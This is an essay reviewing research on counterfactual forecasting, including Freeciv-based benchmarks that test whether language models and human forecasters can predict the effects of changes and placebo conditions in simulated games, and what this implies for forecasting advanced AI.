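Charles River Analytics' *The "What If" Continuum* describes a $4.5 million project to stop analysts from following a single line of reasoning. In its five-stage process, analysts collect information, generate several possible paths, draw a picture of the problem, reason about the paths and then make a forecast. McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) report in *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis* that the team produced five versions of the process for five sets of challenges. They present this as a sign of flexibility, but it could also mean that a method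 has to be refitted to each new world, which would be a drawback for applying it to AI.

Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who had led the Good Judgment Project, entered an IARPA tournament on counterfactual forecasting. Mellers says in Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that they checked the forecasts against simulated games.

IARPA does not seem to have published accuracy results for the whole programme. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, gives some figures. The poster doesn't name FOCUS, but IARPA funded the work under a contract whose number is two higher than Charles River's. Teams of three people spent twelve hours over six days analysing one of five simulations, which included the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. Each team considered three changes to the history of a game and answered six questions about each. The members drew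 up a causal model with at least five factors, made their own forecasts, discussed their disagreements and revised.

Widmer and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine the three members' forecasts. Including each person's earlier forecasts as well as their final one reduced the error by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to people who had performed well in training reduced it by only 0.0007. Giving more weight to people who were accurate about the game's factual outcomes increased it by 0.0019.

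These differences are tiny and could be due to chance, but they don't support the assumption that someone who is right about what happened will also be right about what would have happened. A judge relies on that assumption when inferring skill from the branch that occurred.

### Five hundred pieces of gold

FRI's *ForecastBench-Sim* uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, develop technologies and fight. After 60 turns, forecasters receive a report on the game and predict its state between 30 and 210 turns later. A sample report has roughly 300 lines of text and six maps, and describes a game in which the leading civilization, the Komi, has 19 cities, a despotic government and 261 pieces of gold.

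The researchers can copy the saved game, change something and let the copy run on. They tried two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 pieces of gold to its treasury. The extra gold would nearly triple the Komi's savings. Forecasters hear about the change before they predict, so these are interventional forecasts.

The researchers calculate an "intervention gain" to test whether telling a language model about the change improves its forecast. They score two of the model's forecasts against the altered game: the one it made for the ordinary game and the one it made after being given the change. The gain is positive if the second forecast is closer to what happened in the altered game.

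Suppose a model gives a 20% chance that a civilization will have more than 1,000 pieces of gold by turn 180. After hearing that the civilization has become a republic, it says 40%. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the possible results are:

| Gold in the altered game | Penalty for 20% | Penalty for 40% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 or less | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |

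All nine models in the main comparison had positive average gains for both changes, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. Some of the gain from the gold may reflect simple addition, because several questions are about the size of treasuries. The republic is a better test of reasoning, since a forecaster has to work out how a new government would affect money, cities and research. *ForecastBench-Sim* presents both experiments as demonstrations, not a full test.

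### Why was the score 0.360?

The researchers also tested whether models react merely to the word "if" by giving Claude Opus 4.5 a placebo, a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score was nearly the same with the placebo (0.165) as without any condition (0.169). When the condition was a real change to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

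The gains can be positive even though the score worsened from 0.169 to 0.360. The gain compares two forecasts for the same altered game, while the change in score presumably compares a forecast for the ordinary game with one for the altered game, which may have been much harder to predict.

In the invented example, suppose the civilization has less than 1,000 pieces of gold in the ordinary game and more than 1,000 in the altered game. The model was right to raise its forecast, but its penalty still rises from 0.04 to 0.36 because it didn't raise the forecast enough. If the civilization has less than 1,000 in both games, the penalty rises from 0.04 to 0.16 because the model raised its forecast too much.

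*ForecastBench-Sim* doesn't explain which of these happened to Opus 4.5, which isn't among the nine models with published gains. Scoring the model's original forecasts against the altered game would show whether hearing about the republic helped, in which case they would score worse than 0.360, or hurt, in which case they would score better. The placebo test shows that Opus 4.5 responded to the content of the condition, but not that the response improved its forecasts.

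People found the game hard to forecast too. In a small pilot, ten members of the public answered 24 questions about cities, technologies and treasuries in two apparently unaltered games. For each answer, they divided their probability among five ranges. On an error measure where lower is better, individuals averaged 0.171 and their combined forecast scored 0.154, both worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly. The researchers treat the pilot as a check that people can do the task at all, so it isn't a useful benchmark for human skill.

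### A larger test with better placebos

In *CivWorldBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the same game for a much larger test, with eleven models and eleven kinds of change, such as giving a civilization money, destroying some of its cities or making its leader more aggressive. Their placebos were trivial changes of the same kind. For example, they raised a leader's aggression by 90 points in the main version and by 3 in the placebo. They also reran each game without any change for comparison.

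The score measures how well the models predicted the size of each effect. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change makes a civilization lose two cities and the model predicts a loss of six, the model is off by four cities, while a prediction of no effect would be off by two. The model's score is then 1 − 4/2 = −1.

All eleven models scored below zero in the main setting. The best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine scored below −0.3. They did somewhat better at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall. Ten were right more than half the time, but the best was right only 65% of the time.

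The main problem was that the models overreacted to trivial changes. They changed their forecasts about as much for these placebos as for the real changes. Opus 4.5, by contrast, had ignored an empty "if". The other models may have treated the mention of a change as evidence that it mattered.

Human forecasters could easily do the same when a survey asks them to imagine a dramatic condition. An organiser could test for this without waiting for any outcome by including a few conditions that should make no difference. A survey about extinction, for example, could ask about a leading AI company moving its headquarters to another city. If a forecaster's probability of extinction doubles under that condition, the organiser has good reason to doubt their answers about the serious conditions.

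Luck also makes the games hard to predict. A change can alter the sequence of random numbers that the game uses, so two copies drift apart for reasons unrelated to the change. Li and colleagues estimate that even someone who knew every rule and hidden detail of the game could score only about 0.39 on the size of the effects. As a remedy, *ForecastBench-Sim* suggests that future work replay each game many times with different random numbers and score forecasts against how often the event happens. That frequency would be close to the objective chance that some philosophers want a forecast to match.

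### Does ordinary forecasting skill carry over?

A simulator lets researchers compare a forecaster's record in ordinary games with its record in altered ones, which is impossible in the real world. Li and colleagues emphasise that models that are good at forecasting ordinary games aren't reliably good at predicting the effects of changes. GLM-5.3, for example, was best at forecasting quantities in ordinary games but got the direction of an effect right only 57% of the time.

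Their figures are a little more favourable than that suggests. Across the eleven models, the ordinary forecasting score has a correlation of about 0.7 with the score for the size of effects and about 0.5 with the score for their direction. Part of this may arise because models that failed to answer some questions lost points on every measure. The ordinary score is therefore some guide to which model will handle a changed world best, but a poor guide to whether any of them will handle it well, because the model with the best ordinary score still did worse than predicting no effect.

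Researchers can also examine the steps between the condition and the outcome. Li and colleagues asked some models to predict the game at intermediate turns before giving a final answer. Between 4.7% and 9.5% of the predictions beat a simple extension of past trends on the final answer but not at the intermediate turns. In these cases, the models reached a good answer through a poor account of the steps before it, and a judge who saw only the final score would have missed this.

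### From Freeciv to the real world

Some weaknesses found in the game also appear elsewhere. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked models to forecast ranges for quantities such as a civilization's treasury. More capable models gave better forecasts 30 turns ahead but worse ones 210 turns ahead. The stronger models recognised rapid growth sooner but assumed it would continue for too long, so they were badly wrong when a civilization collapsed.

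Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on Covid, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, but not influenza, where growth was less explosive. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was forecasting prices in Brazil in the late 1980s. Its reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. This is a concern for anyone using a model to forecast AI revenue or computing power, which also grow fast and could stop growing suddenly.

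Models that score higher in the game also seem to do better on real questions. Li and colleagues report correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 between their overall score and several rankings of real-world forecasting, although each comparison included only four to six models. But those rankings cover only events that happened, not unrealised branches.

Knowledge of a particular world may matter more than general skill. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol some tools and a manual that combined the game's rules with patterns from 447 other games. The share of effects whose direction it predicted correctly rose from 63% to 76%, and its score for their size rose from −0.60 to 0.13. It also reacted much less to the placebos. Switching to any of the other ten models would have improved the score for size less than the manual and tools did.

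Nobody has a manual like that for advanced AI. A superforecaster who does well in altered Freeciv games has shown they can take a condition seriously, trace its effects and avoid overreacting when they know how the game world works. That is a good reason to trust those parts of their reasoning about AI, but it doesn't show that they are right about whether AI systems will seek power or how governments would respond to a million deaths. Freeciv's opponents also follow fixed rules, and *ForecastBench-Sim* warns that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

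*ForecastBench-Sim* suggests matching the simulator to the question, using epidemic models for outbreaks and simulated societies for how people behave under social pressure. Epidemic models can draw on many past outbreaks, but a simulator of advanced AI would have to rely on its designer's opinions. If Kokotajlo designed it, AI systems would presumably often seek power and succeed, whereas in Thorstad's version they would hardly ever do so. An arms treaty might prevent many catastrophes in the first version and almost none in the second. Running either version a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the treaty's effect within that version, but it wouldn't show which designer was right about AI.
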